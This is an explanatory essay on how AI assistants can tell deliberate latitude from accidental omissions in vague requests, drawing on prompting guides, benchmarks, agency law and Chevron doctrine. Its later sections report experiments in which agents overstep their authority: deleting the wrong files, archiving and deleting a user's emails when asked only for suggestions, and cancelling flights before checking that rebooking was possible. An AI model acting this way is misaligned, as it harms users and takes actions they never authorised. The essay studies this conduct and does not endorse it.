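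The old system prompt also limited code comments to one short line. Anthropic could not know what code a user would bring, and the limit was wrong for very complex code and for users with other preferences. It accepted those errors because older models wrote worse comments without the limit. The new version tells Claude to match the commenting style of the surrounding code. This is still a requirement, but Claude applies it after seeing the code. The coordinator could do the same by replacing "half a page on home visits" with "as much space as the incident log justifies".

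Both companies also warn against prescribing steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that detailed procedures left over from older models can add noise, narrow the model's search for a solution and make its answers mechanical. It recommends describing the outcome and the limits, and keeping words such as "always" and "never" for rules with no exceptions. Anthropic says that skills (reusable instructions for a particular kind of task) written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" for Claude Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its output. These warnings concern constraint as well as clutter, since a prescribed step limits what the assistant can do. But neither company gives a figure for the damage, and both are describing their own products.

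Examples are harder to classify because an example adds no requirement, but a model may treat it as one. Anthropic says that examples of how to use a tool now limit the range of approaches its newest models take, and Thariq Shihipar told Willison that Claude was "more creative than the examples we gave it".

### Whether there is a best amount of detail

If too little detail and too much both make the output worse, the best request should lie in between. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, looked for this pattern in 20 open models. They removed one to three sentences from stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles, and asked each model to fill the gap with five levels of instruction. Another model rated the results from 1 to 5.

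| Instructions | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None, only the text with its gap | 3.70 |
| One general instruction | 3.76 |
| A paragraph describing the parts of the task | 3.80 |
| The parts of the task as a bulleted list | 3.78 |
| The same list, with worked examples | 3.64 |

The ratings rise and then fall, but nearly all of the fall comes at the last step, where the researchers added examples. The detailed list did almost as well as the paragraph. One very small model, which dropped from 3.32 to 2.33, accounts for about a third of the average decline at that step, although 17 others also got worse and only two improved. The result fits the companies' warnings about examples, but it doesn't support the idea that detailed task descriptions do harm. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading models.

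Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, combined three additions to a prompt: an answer format, a professional persona, and language about urgency or importance. They gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations. For GPT-4o mini, the separately measured effects of one set of three additions predicted a score of 85.4%, but the model scored 73.2% when they were combined. They call this 12.2-point gap "degradation", and it shows that testing instructions one at a time can mislead a developer.

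However, GPT-4o mini scored 73.8% with no additions, so the combination with the largest gap did only 0.6 points worse than the bare prompt, a difference of one problem in 164. Of the 16 three-part combinations that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini received, 13 beat the bare prompt, one tied and two solved one fewer problem. Some pairs of additions lowered scores more. GPT-4o, for instance, dropped from 79.3% to 75.0% with a required format and a generic persona. The two newer GPT-4.1 models showed no consistent extra loss from combining additions, and o3-mini rose from an oddly low 59.8% to about 88% when the prompt required a format. Telling a model that it is a senior developer, or that someone will lose their job, also adds no requirements for the program, so the study bears only loosely on requests with many real requirements.

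Mikinka (2025), in *Universal Conditional Logic*, proposes an exact formula and names the pattern the over-specification paradox. Specification runs from 0 to 1, and quality peaks at 0.509:

quality = specification ÷ 0.509, up to the peak

quality = 1 − 4 × (specification − 0.509)², beyond it

The data don't support this as a general law. Mikinka tested five versions of one prompt for turning mathematical notation into text that a computer can read aloud. Their specification levels ran from 0.30 to 0.40, so all five lay on the rising side of the curve, and there are no data for the falling side.

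The curve fits badly on the rising side too. It predicts a quality of 0.784 for the version at 0.40, which Mikinka scores at 0.023, while the best version was at 0.35. That failure is less clear than it looks, because 0.023 is the share of answers that were correct, whereas the other four scores are the shares of answers in a valid file format. Measured by valid format, the failed version scored 0.841, higher than the least specified one. The formula also implies that a fully specified prompt would score about 0.04, which would be hard to reconcile with the success of pasting the trustees' exact table of rates into a request.

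### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects now keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared how four agents performed on the same programming tasks with and without such files. For 138 tasks from 12 projects, the study used files written by the projects' developers. For these and another 300 tasks, it also used files that the agents generated.

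The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while the automatic ones lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other. All three differences were small enough to be due to chance. The automatic files increased the cost of a task by 20–23% on average, and the developers' files by up to 19%. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) cites this research as showing that instruction files generally reduce success, but the significance tests don't support that.

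The agents followed the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the cost. The length of a file had no significant effect on how well the agents did, which suggests that extra instructions don't steadily reduce quality.

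The experiment could have missed some of the files' benefit. Each task came with a detailed description, so the files had little to add, and an agent succeeded if its code passed the tests. Files that get an agent to use a project's own tools and conventions could make its code much easier to accept without making it pass more tests. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend files for unusual conventions that an agent couldn't learn from the project's other documents.

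Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer agents. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 53.3% of its tasks without an instruction file and 55.6% with one. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points, so it can't rule out a useful gain or a moderate loss. Khatri found that in the runs that came closest to passing, the agents mostly lacked skill at the task, not information about the project.

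In one project, the file did include a useful fact, that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per task without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the work took about 23% less time with the file. This result comes from only five tasks and could be due to chance. But *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), which compared the same tasks with and without the files, also found that agents finished sooner and wrote fewer tokens with them, according to Khatri's summary. Instructions can therefore add work by requiring another check, or save work by pointing out that a check is slow.

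### What an open request gets by default

The case for shorter requests depends on the assistant using its freedom well. It often can't when the request leaves out something the person needs. In AM-Bench, leaving out the goal changed the success rate far more than any instruction file did in these studies. Even when any answer would do, a model may give only a narrow range of the possible answers.

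Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked each of 25 language models for a metaphor about time 50 times, with settings that allow random variation. The answers formed two main clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. The prompt permitted almost anything, but different companies' models kept returning to the same ideas. OpenAI acknowledges something similar in design work, and its GPT-5.5 guide points developers to instructions for avoiding the model's habits, such as generic banners, decorative gradients and boxes inside boxes.

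This sameness probably also explains some of the models' success at meeting unstated requirements. Yang and colleagues suggest that models guess format so well because training has built in the most widely shared preferences. People can therefore leave a lot unsaid when they want what most people want, as with a volunteer handbook, where a conventional layout is easy to use. But if they leave a choice open in the hope of a surprise, they are more likely to get what everyone else got.

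In that case, a constraint can improve the result by ruling out the usual answer. "No rivers and no weavers" permits fewer metaphors, but it leads the model to some it would otherwise rarely write. The coordinator could also add "don't open with a mission statement" and still let the assistant choose what comes first.

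## How to tell intended latitude from an accidental omission

A coordinator who writes "you choose what comes first" explicitly leaves the order open. The original eight words contain no such statement, so the assistant needs other evidence, and every kind it can use is sometimes misleading.

### What silence is worth

Silence is some evidence of latitude, because people who care about something often mention it. Abbaschian cites the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that listeners expect a speaker to supply as much information as the exchange needs. A listener with this expectation will assume that the coordinator doesn't care about whatever they left out. The more likely the coordinator would have been to mention a preference, the safer that assumption is.

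Say the coordinator is happy to leave 40% of points to the assistant and has a preference about the other 60%. If they never announce that a point is open, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of latitude, given silence = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × chance that a preference goes unmentioned)

Assume a 40% chance, before considering the coordinator's silence, that a matter was left open on purpose. If the coordinator would mention a preference about it four times out of five, a preference goes unmentioned 20% of the time, and silence raises the chance of latitude to 0.4 ÷ 0.52, or 77%. Some matters, such as who sets the expenses rates, are so familiar that the coordinator would mention a preference only one time in ten, and the chance is then 0.4 ÷ 0.94, or 43%. If a matter never crossed the coordinator's mind, the chance stays at 40%.

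People sometimes say that a point is open, as one participant did when writing to an AI in a study by Petridis and colleagues. If this coordinator did so half the time, the 77% would fall to about 63%, because fewer of the unmentioned points would be open.

### Signs of latitude and how they mislead

Words that hand over a choice are the best evidence, but the assistant still has to work out what they cover. "The rest is up to you", after three sentences about headings and fonts, probably covers the order of the sections but probably not emailing forty volunteers. Casual wording is harder to interpret. *The Art of the Loose Prompt*, a short essay on writing requests, describes two meanings of "or something" after a figure. The person may mean that the figure is roughly right and the assistant should check it, or may not care and want the assistant to choose. The essay calls the second case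 "delegation", though "indifference" is more accurate. It advises people to mark what they know, what they suspect and what they are handing over.

Detail elsewhere in the request can also suggest that an omission was deliberate. If the coordinator has specified the font, the heading sizes and the position of the page numbers, they would probably have mentioned an order if they wanted one. But people write about whatever is on their minds, and a coordinator who has just had an argument about fonts may specify the font and forget the order. In the research questions that Wen and colleagues collected, only 21% of the incomplete first versions lacked more than one type of information. A researcher could define a question's scope carefully and still omit how they wanted the answer judged.

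The assistant can also consider who has the missing information. The assistant can read the incident log and the coordinator hasn't, so the coordinator may have left the length of the home-visits section open on purpose. Only the coordinator knows about the minibus, so it wouldn't make sense to leave that for the assistant to work out. But this sign depends on what the person believes the assistant can see. A coordinator who thinks the trustees' minutes are in the shared folder may not mention the rates because they expect the assistant to find them there.

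Past corrections show what a person cared about before. If the coordinator moved "Safety" to the front last year, the assistant has a good reason to put it there again, unless last year's handbook was for a different group, such as night-shift volunteers. A lack of corrections is weaker evidence, because the coordinator may have disliked something in an earlier draft and put up with it. Abbaschian reports that in ordinary conversation people stop to fix a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, but do so less when they know they are talking to an artificial agent.

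Convention fills many gaps without anyone noticing. Someone who tidies a document normally rearranges it without rewriting the policies in it. But people differ in what they find normal. Abbaschian describes the graded salience hypothesis, which holds that listeners favour the meaning most familiar to them and can therefore misread a speaker even when they reason carefully. An assistant that has learned from thousands of company handbooks may have a different idea of what a handbook usually contains than a charity of forty neighbours does.

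Finally, a person can't deliberately leave open a point they could not have foreseen. The coordinator never thought about the print shop's closing time, so they neither delegated that problem nor made a decision about it and forgot to mention it. They might still have delegated unforeseen problems in general, by writing "deal with whatever comes up". The assistant can easily misjudge what was foreseeable, because after an hour in the folder, a gap the coordinator never noticed may seem obvious to it.

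Applied to two of the gaps in the handbook request, the signs come out as follows.

| Sign | Order of the sections | Expenses policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words that hand over the choice | "Tidy up" loosely includes rearranging | "Tidy up" doesn't stretch to what people may claim |
| Detail elsewhere | Only a deadline, so little help | Only a deadline, so little help |
| Who holds the missing fact | The assistant can see what a new volunteer needs first | The trustees and the coordinator |
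| Past corrections | The order changed with most editions | The rates changed only after trustees' meetings |
| Convention | Editors reorder documents | Editors leave policy to whoever sets it |
| Could the person have foreseen the gap? | Yes, it is part of most tidying | Perhaps not, if they never imagined that anyone would touch the rates |

(The entries for past corrections suppose that the old versions in the folder show this pattern.)

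The signs are clear enough for the assistant to choose an order and leave the rates alone, but they aren't independent. The ordinary meaning of "tidy up" is a convention, so an assistant that counted the wording and the convention as separate evidence would be too confident. A coordinator who wanted a new expenses policy could also have left the same evidence.

### Trying out different results

Wagner and colleagues distinguish indifference from unstated preferences, which suggests a more direct approach. The assistant can draft several plausible results that differ on the open point and ask itself whether the coordinator would care which one they got.

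A few lines of each draft are usually enough. For the length, the assistant imagines a ten-page handbook and a fourteen-page one, and has no reason to expect a complaint about either. For the order, it sketches a version that starts with safety, another that follows a volunteer's first month, and a third in alphabetical order. The coordinator would object to the alphabetical version, for reasons the assistant can work out from the purpose of a handbook. For the expenses policy, it compares mileage rates of 45p and 40p. The coordinator would certainly care which one the handbook gives, but the assistant can't work out the right rate by thinking about handbooks.

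The test shows whether the person cares, but not whether they wanted to decide, because a person who delegates cares too. So the assistant also has to ask whether it could pick the better draft without learning anything more from the person.

| Would the person care which draft they got? | Could the assistant pick the better one unaided? | Likely explanation | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
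| No | There is no better one | Indifference | Picks any |
| Yes | Yes, from the work and its purpose | Delegation | Chooses and can give a reason |
| Yes | No, the person has a fact or decision it lacks | Accidental omission | Asks, or leaves things as they are |
| The assistant can't predict | No, and the person might not know either | Unformed preference | Shows samples |

Even when the assistant expects an objection, a question is worth asking only if answering it would take less time than a wrong guess would waste.

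The test depends on the drafts being different, and an assistant's sketches of a handbook may be as alike as the models' metaphors for time. If every draft opens with a mission statement, the assistant won't discover that this coordinator can't stand them. The assistant also has to predict the coordinator's reaction, which it can misjudge as badly as the original silence. The test works best when the drafts differ on a fact, such as a rate or a date, and less well when they differ in taste.

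### How the law reads an agent's instructions

Courts have long had to decide what one person may do for another when the instructions don't cover the situation. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from a summary of American agency law, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the action. That belief must rest on what the principal has said or done, so the principal's private wishes don't decide the question.

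Under the detailed rule reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf. A mechanic told to fix the brakes may use a particular socket without asking, but isn't authorised to open a laboratory to develop better brakes.

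If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs, however unusual. Otherwise the agent must read the phrase as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context, the circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal. So if the coordinator has always used "tidy up" to mean "fix the spelling", an assistant that remembers this can't use the ordinary meaning instead.

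Authority is also limited by the purpose for which the principal gave it. In one of Open Casebook's problems, an agent hired to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a contract of sale, but not one that also waives the buyer's right to sue over being bullied at school. In a real case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it. Similarly, a coordinator who connected an assistant to the charity's email in March to chase late replies to an invitation hasn't authorised it to send out a handbook in June.

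For the handbook, the assistant has implied authority to open the old versions and save a new file, since it can't tidy anything otherwise. Emailing the volunteers is neither necessary nor incidental to tidying. Deleting the old versions is a closer case, because "tidy up" can include throwing things away. But if the folder's history shows that the treasurer opened last year's handbook on Monday, the assistant has reason to know that someone still uses it, and a reasonable reader of the request would keep it.

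The agency rule is a standard for the agent's conduct, and an agent can act reasonably and still misread the principal. Reasonable readers also disagree about what a request permits, as human annotators do when researchers ask them. The rule is therefore a sensible minimum standard for an assistant, but an assistant that meets it may still not do what the coordinator wanted.

### Does a gap in a statute delegate?

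For forty years American courts also had a rule that treated gaps in the law as delegation. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron U. S. A. v. Natural Res. Def. Council* (1984) concerned the phrase "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency let states count a whole plant as one source, which eased the permit rules, rather than count each polluting device separately. The Court held that when a statute is silent or ambiguous on a point, judges should accept any permissible reading by the agency that administers it, even if they would have read it differently.

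Later decisions justified this by presuming Congress understood that agencies would resolve ambiguities in the statutes they carried out. Agencies had technical expertise, and they answered to an elected president when they balanced competing interests. The presumption applied whether Congress had left the gap deliberately or by oversight.

The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, mainly because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to decide questions of law themselves. The majority also rejected *Chevron*'s presumption that an ambiguity in a statute is a delegation to the agency, writing that a presumption about intentions is acceptable only so far as it approximates reality. Congress may have been unable to agree on an answer or may never have considered the question, the majority reasoned, and many or perhaps most ambiguities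 may be unintentional.

The majority accepted that statutes can delegate, either expressly, by telling an agency to define a term, or through a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court must then recognise the delegation, fix its boundaries and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. An assistant that followed this approach would look for the coordinator's "up to you" or "any sensible order" and wouldn't treat silence alone as delegation.

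Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, agreed that gaps don't always reflect an intention to delegate, but thought the majority drew the wrong conclusion from this. She argued that somebody has to fill a gap whatever its cause, so the law needs a default, and the best one is what Congress would generally want. She gave examples of statutory questions that expertise could help answer, such as how different one population of squirrels must be from another to count as "distinct" under the Endangered Species Act. She also noted that Congress could have opted out of the *Chevron* rule in any statute, and knew of only two times in forty years when it had.

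Her argument shows that finding an accidental omission doesn't settle who should fill it. The coordinator forgot to mention the treasurer, and the assistant still has to decide what to do with the old files. If it does what most coordinators would want from someone who knows less about the charity than they do, it will leave the files where they are. The same default can let the assistant choose the headings, because it is good at that.

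### What the people who wrote the gaps said

Gluck and Bressman (2013) asked about these doctrines in a survey of 137 congressional staff who draft legislation. Of these drafters, 91% said that one reason for ambiguity is a wish to leave decisions to an agency. But 92% also cited lack of time, 93% the complexity of the issue, and 99% the need for consensus. Most of those who knew *Chevron* said that ambiguity sometimes signals delegation but often doesn't.

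Their answers depended heavily on what the gap was about.

| Kind of gap | Drafters who said they mean agencies to fill it |
|---|---|
| Details of implementation | 99% |
| Matters within the agency's expertise | 93% |
| Questions of major economic significance | 38% |
| Questions of major political significance | 33% |
| Major policy questions | 28% |

These are percentages of drafters, not of gaps, so someone who had once left a detail to an agency on purpose could count towards the 91% even if all their other ambiguities came from a rushed deadline. The survey therefore can't show how often Congress meant to delegate, and Kagan called the ratio of deliberate to unintended gaps uncertain. The survey does suggest that a question's importance is a useful sign of whether it was left open on purpose. The order of the sections is like an implementation detail, while the expenses rates are closer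 to major policy, at least for a small charity.

Congress differs from one person writing to an assistant in several ways. It has hundreds of members, and Manning (2015) concludes that the survey doesn't overcome the long-standing doubt about whether a legislature has intentions at all. *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Bressman and Gluck's second article on the survey, stresses how much staffing, structure and process determine the details of drafting. The coordinator has no committee to satisfy. If they left something out, it was probably because they were in a hurry or thought it obvious. An assistant can find out which by asking, whereas Congress has to pass another law to clarify what it meant.

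Legislators also know the rules others will use to interpret their writing, at least better than most users do. Among the drafters, 82% had heard of *Chevron*, and 29% said it made them think about how precisely to write. After the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (Barczewski, 2024) suggested that Congress might write more specific statutes or delegate more expressly. A coordinator can't adjust in the same way to a default they have never heard of. People need to know whether assistants treat silence as permission before anyone can fairly infer much from what they leave out.

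Much of *Loper Bright* concerns the powers of courts and agencies. No judge is involved when the coordinator asks the assistant for something, so the decision doesn't show who should resolve an ambiguous request. More usefully for assistants, the majority and Kagan agreed that a gap can have several causes and only some of them are a choice to delegate.

### What research agents do with a gap

Research agents usually don't detect missing information. After collecting the reworded questions described earlier, Wen and colleagues removed or blurred the same kinds of information in three existing sets of research questions, producing 1,922 incomplete versions. Some lacked only the scope, a technical term or a preference about the answer, while others lacked all such information that the original contained. Three agents answered the complete and incomplete versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each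 answer against the requirements of the complete question.

The results for the versions with everything removed were as follows.

| Question set and agent | Score, complete question | Score, incomplete question | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA, DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.294 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 0.215 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
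| ResearchQA, Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.334 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench, DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.308 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 | 0.524 | 0.377 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| ScholarQA-Bench, Tongyi | 0.438 | 0.207 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.258 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench, GPT-5.4 | 0.391 | 0.214 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
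| DeepResearch Bench, Tongyi | 0.431 | 0.259 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Scores fell by 28% to 65%. Removing only the scope or only the technical terms usually lowered them significantly too, while removing only the preferences had less effect. But the agents' citations remained about as accurate. With everything removed, 68.8% of GPT-5.4's citations supported the claims attached to them, against 70.9% for the complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking the references would therefore not have revealed that the report answered a different question.

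One question was about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as an inhaled mist after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question was about how methotrexate treats moderate-to-severe eczema, and removing "moderate-to-severe" left a perfect score unchanged. The variation test could have separated these cases. Drafts about the throat and the lungs would differ in ways any doctor would care about, while drafts with and without the severity of the eczema would have been much the same.

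Like AM-Bench, the experiment treated every gap as an accidental omission, though someone who wanted a broad survey of the drug might have preferred the answer about lungs. The "No sign of noticing" column is based only on the agent's recorded reasoning and its answer, so it would include an agent that noticed the gap but didn't write that down.

In three of the four types of incomplete question, scores fell more in runs where an agent stated an assumption than in runs where it noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that this may be because agents notice the worst gaps, not because stating assumptions does harm. Suppose there are 100 mild gaps, each of which lowers an answer's score by 10 points, and 100 severe ones that lower it by 40. The agent notices 10 of the mild gaps and 50 of the severe ones, and states an assumption each time, which recovers 5 points. Runs with a stated assumption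 then lose 30 points on average and the rest lose about 21, even though stating an assumption always helped.

average loss with an assumption = (10 × 5 + 50 × 35) ÷ 60 = 30 points

average loss without one = (90 × 10 + 50 × 40) ÷ 140 ≈ 21 points

The runs with assumptions look 9 points worse, although the assumption helped every time. To measure the real effect, someone would have to give an agent the same incomplete question many times and decide at random each time whether it must state its assumptions.

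The scores also don't reflect the user's chance to correct a wrong assumption. A doctor who reads "I have assumed you mean bleeding in the lungs" can reply that they meant the throat, but here nobody replied and the judge scored the first answer. Nobody answered clarifying questions either. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18.1% of its runs on incomplete ResearchQA questions, and if those runs counted as failed answers, they explain part of its loss.

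When they had less information, the agents also searched with fewer words from the person's question and more that did not come from the question, earlier searches or the documents they had found. Wen and colleagues propose that a rise in such words could be a sign to an agent that something is missing. For the coordinator's assistant, the equivalent would be noticing that it was writing about parking permits when no old handbook or message had mentioned parking.

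### When there is no intention to recover

All these methods assume that the person has either made the choice or handed it over, but a coordinator who has no view yet about tone has done neither. Similarly, 77% of the drafters in Washington said that not knowing the best answer was a cause of ambiguity.

An unformed preference can look like an omission until the assistant asks about it. If the assistant asks about the expenses rates, the coordinator replies at once that the trustees set them. But the coordinator may answer a question about tone with "friendly, I suppose", and an assistant that treats this as a firm requirement will produce a chatty draft that the coordinator dislikes. Hesitant answers, objections without alternatives, and a change of mind on seeing a sample all suggest that the person had no definite preference.

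The assistant can then help the coordinator form a view by writing the welcome paragraph in two tones before it writes the other thirteen pages. Both samples should have the same facts and length. If one were chatty and short and the other formal and long, the coordinator's choice wouldn't show whether tone or length had mattered. The tones should also differ enough that the coordinator isn't choosing between two slight variations on the assistant's usual one.

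Timing matters because, as Wen and colleagues point out, someone who notices an omission only after reading a long report has to work out what went wrong, rewrite the request and wait for the whole job again. The assistant can settle the contents and order first and the tone last, when changing it affects nothing else. If the coordinator can't look at samples, the assistant can write plainly and mention that the tone is easy to change. It should treat a reaction like "less chatty" as a decision about this handbook only, since the coordinator may want something different in the next newsletter.

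Samples don't help in the same way when the coordinator hasn't decided whether the volunteers should receive the handbook before the meeting. The assistant can draft the email and show it to the coordinator, but it can't send it as an experiment.

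## How often open requests lead to unauthorised actions

Giving an assistant freedom over the work but no authority to act is safe only if the assistant notices when it reaches the limit of that freedom. While tidying the handbook, it has to recognise that deleting last year's edition is a different kind of step from moving a heading. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether assistants do this. All of them used tasks that offer an opportunity to overreach, so they don't show how often assistants overreach in ordinary use, but they help explain what makes it more likely.

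### When the person doesn't say which one

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on software operations tasks, such as deleting a stale code branch or restarting a service. Their test, UnderSpecBench, has 69 task families, each based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. Within a family, only the wording of the instruction changes, while the files, the tools and the one correct action stay the same.

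| What the wording varies | Levels | At one end | At the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of intent | 4 | States the action in full | Gives little context, with hints that the system is live |
| Certainty of target | 4 | Names one object exactly | "The old one", where several objects fit |
| Reach of consequences | 2 | A contained system | A shared or live system, where a mistake spreads and can't be undone |

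This makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings for each family, or 2,208 instructions in total. For the charity, the clearest wording might be "Delete handbook-2023 from the drafts folder", and one of the vaguest might be "Get rid of the old one" when the folder holds four old handbooks.

The researchers ran five combinations of model and harness with approval prompts switched off. Scripts then compared the system's state before and after each run. A run was a safe success if the agent did what the person intended and nothing more. The agent crossed a boundary if it acted on the wrong object, or did something broader or more destructive than the job needed.

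The paper's abstract gives the rate of boundary violations as 55.8–67.8% of runs. The introduction gives the same figures as a share of the runs in which the agent acted, and the detailed results confirm the second reading. For example, OpenAI's Codex running the model Codex-5.1-mini crossed a boundary in 32.6% of all runs and succeeded safely in 15.5%:

32.6 ÷ (32.6 + 15.5) = 67.8%

| Harness and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary, of all runs | Crossed a boundary, of runs in which it acted | Asked a question instead |
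|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

DeepSeek crossed the most boundaries overall because it acted so often. When it acted, it crossed a boundary no more often than Haiku in Claude Code, which stopped to ask in nearly half of its runs.

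How clearly the instruction identified its target mattered most. When it named one object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent that knows which file the person means can often work out what they want done with it, but if four files fit the description, even a skilled agent can't tell which one to delete.

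This complicates the rule that silence gives no authority to delete. A coordinator who writes "Get rid of the old one" has authorised a deletion, and an assistant that only checks whether it may delete things will go ahead. But permission to delete covers a particular object, so the assistant also has to ask which object the coordinator means. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, presumably because "Which of these four?" is an easy question to write. Even with a fully named target, though, agents did more than the job needed in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted.

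How far the consequences could reach made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or live ones, with about the same share of safe successes. The kind of task mattered much more. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4–37.6% of runs when the task was to change one self-contained thing, such as a draft release or a build folder. They did so in 59.8% of runs for tasks that controlled deployment and traffic, and 77.2% for tasks that controlled shared infrastructure. At the charity, the coordinator might ask an assistant to let one new volunteer see the handbook, and the assistant could make the same kind of mistake by opening the whole folder to everyone with the link.

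UnderSpecBench counts only one action per task as correct. At the vaguest level, several objects fit the wording, and an agent failed if it picked any but the intended one, even though a user who didn't care which of four stale files it picked would have accepted the result. Like AM-Bench, UnderSpecBench therefore treats every gap as an accidental omission. Real engineers also have approval steps and considerable background knowledge, and the models tested are well behind today's best.

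### Overreach that does no damage

Some unauthorised actions, such as deleting the wrong database, cause obvious damage, but many turn out to be harmless. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman called Emily who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a sensible list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. She has lost nothing she needed, but she had only asked for suggestions.

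The researchers collected 44 documented cases of overreach and developed them into AuthorizationBench, a test of 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a description of what counts as finishing, and one or more specific actions that the user didn't authorise. In one task, the agent may look up a programming error on a forum but may not post there from the user's account. The agent is always technically able to overreach, but it also always has an authorised way to finish. A simulated user replies only if the agent makes contact.

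Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted every task in three harnesses at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. The models overreached in 19.2% of runs, and rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Agents that finished the job overreached as often as those that didn't, so a finished handbook isn't evidence that the assistant stayed within its authority.

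More reasoning didn't reliably reduce unauthorised actions, which agents took in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Agents also weren't clearly more careful when the unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether it would, they overreached in 17.9% of runs with the harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

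Vague scope is one of 14 kinds of pressure in the tasks, and 118 of the 286 tasks contain a malicious message, so the 19.2% rate isn't specific to open requests. But the malicious messages don't explain the result, because in matched pairs agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%).

### Whether asking first prevents it

In the same experiment, agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Some models ask more than others, but the difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the subject area.

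This is only an association, because the agents chose when to ask. A task with an obvious boundary might prompt an agent to ask and also make it less likely to overstep. In that case, asking would be a sign of an easier task, and forcing an agent to ask on a harder one might do little to prevent overstepping.

The timing of the questions makes the comparison harder to interpret. Of the 313 overreaching runs that included a question, 214 had none until after the first unauthorised action, so those questions can't have prevented it. If these 214 runs move into the group that didn't ask beforehand, the comparison becomes about 4.9% against 25.2%. This much wider gap exaggerates the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps on its second step has had hardly any chance to ask first. Measuring the effect would require an experiment that randomly assigns when an agent must consult the user.

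The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It always replied, and it refused every unauthorised action an agent proposed. A real coordinator may be in a meeting and not reply, or may approve a request without reading it.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed a more damaging version of asking too late. When a traveller wanted to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, some agents cancelled the flight first and only then found and reported that no suitable seat was available. The test pairs each task an agent should carry out with a nearly identical one where it should hold back. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

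### Judging an action and taking it

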